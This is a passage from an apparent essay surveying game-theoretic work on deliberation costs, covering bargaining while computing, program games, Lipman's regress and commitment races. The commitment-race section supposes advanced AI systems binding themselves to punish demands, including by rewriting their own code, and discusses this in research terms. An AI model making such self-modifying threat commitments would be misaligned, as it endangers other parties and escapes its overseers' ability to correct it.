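The standard account also assumes that more time never makes answers worse. In Russell and Subramanian's model this holds because the planner keeps the best answer it has found. But a planner can do that only if it can tell which answer is best. Two copies of an agent playing Chicken, for example, can alternate between crashing and swerving as they add layers of reasoning. Keeping the best answer doesn't help, because every answer looks best given the prediction that produced it.

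Performance profiles usually come from earlier runs on similar problems, so they may not fit an unusual one. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein reduce the preparation needed by predicting further progress while the algorithm runs. This should help with problems that happen to be unusual, but it is less likely to help against an opponent that can make early progress look fast and then stall.

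An opponent that stalls also changes how much an agent loses by waiting. Russell and Subramanian consider a known deadline, a constant penalty per second and a random deadline, all set from outside the agent. In bargaining, this loss depends partly on what the other side believes. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan study agents that don't know each other's deadlines. An offer to share suggests that the agent making it will soon run out of time, so the other should refuse and wait. Rational agents therefore never agree to a real split, and in most cases their patience and attitude to risk make no difference to what they get.

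Looking only one step ahead is risky even for an agent acting alone. Suppose that finding out what B is worth takes two steps, each of which lowers the agent's score by half a point, and that the first step alone reveals nothing. The value of that first step is −0.5, so the agent stops and takes A for 10 points, although taking both steps would have raised its average to 11. Someone who benefits when the agent takes A could exploit this by splitting the information about B into two parts that are useless separately.

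Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, accept such shortcuts for a single agent if it performs reasonably well, but argue that they can be catastrophic in games. If a stopping rule isn't the best available, the agent's owner has a reason to replace it. Even a slight change can lead the other agents to respond in ways that leave everyone much worse off.

### Computing as a move in a bargaining game

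Larson and Sandholm instead treat every step of computing as a move. They describe two delivery companies that each plan routes for their own vans and could save money by pooling their deliveries. The planning problems are too hard to solve exactly. Each company has a fixed number of computing steps and can use each one on its own plan, the other company's plan or a joint plan. Neither company sees what the other computes.

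At the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other accepts, they use the proposer's joint plan, and the other receives the amount offered while the proposer keeps the rest. If it refuses, each uses the plan it made for itself. A strategy therefore covers what to compute after each possible result, what to offer and what to accept. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, call an equilibrium in such strategies a deliberation equilibrium.

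Suppose each company has two steps. A company's own plan is worth 4 after one step, and a second step adds nothing. The joint plan is worth 10 after one step and 12 after two. A plan nobody has worked on is worth 0.

If both companies know who will make the offer, the company receiving it should work on its own plan. Larson and Sandholm proved that this is best whatever the proposer does, because only that plan affects what the company gets by refusing. The proposer spends both steps on the joint plan, offers 4 and keeps 8. They also proved that when progress is predictable, the proposer never needs to divide its time. It works only on the joint plan if that leaves it more, after paying the other company, than it could earn alone. When progress is uncertain, the proposer may switch between plans several times, and may work on the other company's plan to estimate what offer that company would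 accept.

Now suppose a coin toss after the deadline decides who makes the offer. The table shows what a company earns on average if it computes as the other expects, and what it earns if it secretly switches.

| What the companies expect | Computes as expected | Secretly switches |
|---|---|---|
| Both work only on the joint plan | 6 | 7 |
| Both divide their time | 5 | 6 |
| One divides its time, the other works only on the joint plan | 7 for the one that divides its time | 8 |

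If a company expects the other to have no plan of its own, it offers nothing, so the other gains by making a plan. If it expects the other to have a plan, it offers 4 whether or not that plan exists, so the other can save the effort and improve the joint plan instead. In every row, at least one company gains by not doing what the other expects.

Larson and Sandholm proved that some games of this kind have an equilibrium only if the agents randomise over what to compute. Here, each company can divide its time with probability 2/3 and otherwise work only on the joint plan. A company that has divided its time then offers 4 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, while one with the better joint plan always offers 4. Each company earns 5 on average, so together they earn 10, compared with 12 when they knew who would propose. They lose the other 2 because each spends time protecting itself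 against a low offer, and because some low offers fail.

Larson and Sandholm's later model in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* lets the agents negotiate while they compute. An offer may then reveal how far an agent has got in its computation, so the choice of when to stop includes when to make an offer.

The same problem can upset a result about auctions. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. Larson and Sandholm note that this no longer holds once a bidder must decide whether to compute its value. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14 to a bidder, and finding out costs 1. If the only rival bids 10, a bidder who doesn't check bids the average, 9, and loses. A bidder who checks wins half the time and gains 4 when it wins, for an average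 gain of 2 − 1 = 1 after the cost of checking. If the rival bids 2, the bidder wins either way, so checking wastes 1. The bidder therefore has to predict its rival's bid to decide whether to compute its own value.

### When every program has a running cost

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, give a more general model. Each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the actions all the programs take and on how much computing they use. A player may care only that its program runs faster than its rival's.

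In this model, some simple games have no equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but a program that always plays the same move incurs a penalty of 1 point and one that randomises incurs a penalty of 2. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and has a smaller penalty, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to another move. The same holds for any penalties, as long as they are equal for all fixed moves and larger for randomising.

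Removing the penalty for the first 10,000 steps doesn't solve this. A program that tosses fair coins under a time limit can produce only probabilities that are whole numbers divided by a power of 2, so it can't play each move exactly a third of the time. It could toss two coins, assign a move to each of three results, and toss again if it gets two tails, but it might still be tossing at the cutoff. If it plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, its bias towards rock is far too small to matter. Two programs that do this form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another program.

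Halpern and Pass proved that an exact equilibrium exists if the game's payoffs and probabilities are computable and players can randomise among a finite set of deterministic programs without a penalty for doing so. Whether an equilibrium exists can therefore depend on a detail as minor as whether tossing a coin is penalised.

Deducting points for computation can also make players better off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, players who reason backwards from the last round always defect. Halpern and Pass deduct points for using memory. Tit for tat doesn't require counting rounds, but the best reply to it does, because that reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. In their version, defecting in the last round gains 2 points, and points are worth 10% less with each round. With 20 rounds, the gain is worth only about 0.24 points at the start. Deducting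 0.25 points for the memory needed to keep count is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium, so both players cooperate throughout. Each can predict that the other won't find it worthwhile to keep count.

These results assume that the players already know which program is best. Halpern and Pass describe a player who receives an odd number of about 100 binary digits and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. Running a proper test lowers the payoff by 2, so the best program for all such numbers always passes. But for any one number, the best program just prints the correct answer, which takes almost no time. The model subtracts nothing for the work of finding out which program that is. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the programs, but it is much less appropriate for an agent that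 faces a new problem with a deadline.

### Deciding how long to decide

If the time spent searching for a good program counts against the agent, the agent must also decide how long to search, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks whether a model of an agent can include all these decisions without going on forever.

In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or choose a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. It can guess or try to test the number. If it isn't sure that its computer can run the test, it might buy a book of algorithms, but first it has to decide whether the book is worth the price. Each way of resolving its uncertainty is a new option that is itself uncertain.

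Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those same options. Adding levels one after another without end may not be enough, because a procedure could use a computation from each level in turn and so belong to no single level. Lipman continues the construction past the infinite list, using transfinite numbers to count beyond it, and proves that it always reaches a fixed point. The person modelling the agent carries out this construction, so the agent doesn't have to. At the fixed point, we can consistently assume that a limited agent picks the procedure it thinks best.

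This answers a theoretical worry more than a practical one. The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and it takes the agent's first impression of its options as given, even if it is mistaken. In effect, the regress ends in a fallback value that the agent never computed. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure. An outside predictor may not have this limitation, so it could know when the agent will stop before the agent does.

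### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may want to bind themselves before they have had time to think. They may then make their most important choice on a first impression. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, which gives others a reason to threaten it first.

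Suppose two agents can share 10 points. If both think carefully, each gets 5. If one commits to demanding 9 while the other is still thinking, the thinker learns of the demand and accepts 1. If both commit to demanding 9, neither gets anything.

| | Other thinks | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Commit | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each commits with probability 0.8, so they both commit in 64% of cases, and each averages 1.8 points. Thinking longer would be better for the pair, but each agent gains by being the one who stops early.

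An agent moves first if it commits before it has worked out what the other will do, even if it doesn't commit earlier by the clock. An agent that selects a policy early to avoid harmful information is under the same pressure.

Even agents that want only to resist bullies can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that commit to punishing unreasonable demands but use different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose they must divide 10 points, and the second system can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of what the two receive, which gives 5 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the points in proportion to the most each could have received, which gives 6.67 to the first and 3.33 to the second. If the first system insists on 6.67 and the second on 5, their demands exceed the 10 points available, and each may consider the other the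 aggressor.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this outcome and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit applies early, when agents may not yet be capable enough to do so. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI system could bind itself more firmly than a person, by changing its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He presents the problem as possible, without claiming that it is likely.

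The race also depends on the slower agent giving in. If a thinker refuses the remaining 1 point with probability r, committing against it earns 9(1 − r) points on average, which is less than the 5 points from thinking whenever r is above 4/9. Other agents therefore have no incentive to race against a thinker they expect to refuse half the time. However, the thinker has to adopt this rule before it learns of the demand, because once it knows, accepting 1 point is better than getting nothing. The rule is also an early commitment, but a much less dangerous one than a demand for 9.

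*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent can escape this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now defends the proposal more narrowly, as a way to keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster.

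Refusing at random can keep an overlap small. If the system that insists on 5 points instead accepts 3.33 slightly less than 75% of the time, the other system averages just under 5 points by demanding 6.67. It gains nothing from the larger demand, and the two agree in almost three-quarters of cases instead of none. This seems a better fallback than always punishing when the agents' ideas of fairness are close. If their ideas are far apart, most negotiations would still fail.

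Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent confirms or withdraws its own based on what the others have done. This gives agents time to discover a conflict, but they may then race to confirm first.

### Does bounded optimality escape the problem?

Bounded optimality can handle a single predictor after one change to Russell and Subramanian's definition. They compare programs in environments that respond only to actions. If the environment contains a copy of the program, or a predictor that has read it, submitting a different program changes the environment too. So the designer must evaluate each program in the environment that results from choosing it. In the example with options A and B, a program that never checks earns 13 and one that checks earns 11, so the designer picks the first.

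A faster machine can't make up for choosing the wrong program, since the program that checks would earn only 12 even if checking took no time. This undermines a weaker standard that Russell and Subramanian propose because strict bounded optimality is hard to achieve. Their standard accepts a program if it would match every other program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

They construct a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline turns out to be. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. In their example, if this program runs on a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as that of the best program designed for the actual deadline. The proof assumes that having better answers at every moment leads to a higher payoff, which is false if someone pays the agent not to look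 for better answers.

The designer also has to know how the predictor works. Das notes that bounded optimality doesn't specify which problems a designer should expect, and that designing the best agent is usually intractable even when the designer knows this. Both difficulties get worse when other agents respond to the design. Russell and Subramanian assume that each new problem comes from the same fixed distribution, but a predictor that remembers earlier problems can change later ones. They acknowledge that a learning agent may affect the problems it faces next, and that researchers then knew little about such cases.

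If another designer is choosing a program at the same time, there may be no best program. In the bargaining example, the best way to use the computing steps depends on what the other company expects. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a penalty for randomising, whatever program one designer chooses, the other has a reply that would make the first want to switch. The designers are then playing a program game of their own. As in the commitment race, a designer who can see that the other is still working may gain by submitting a cruder program early.

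Judging whole programs therefore solves the problem when there is only one program and its designer knows the predictor's rule. When several designers optimise against each other, the designers face the problem instead of their programs, because they also have to stop searching at some point and submit the best program they have.
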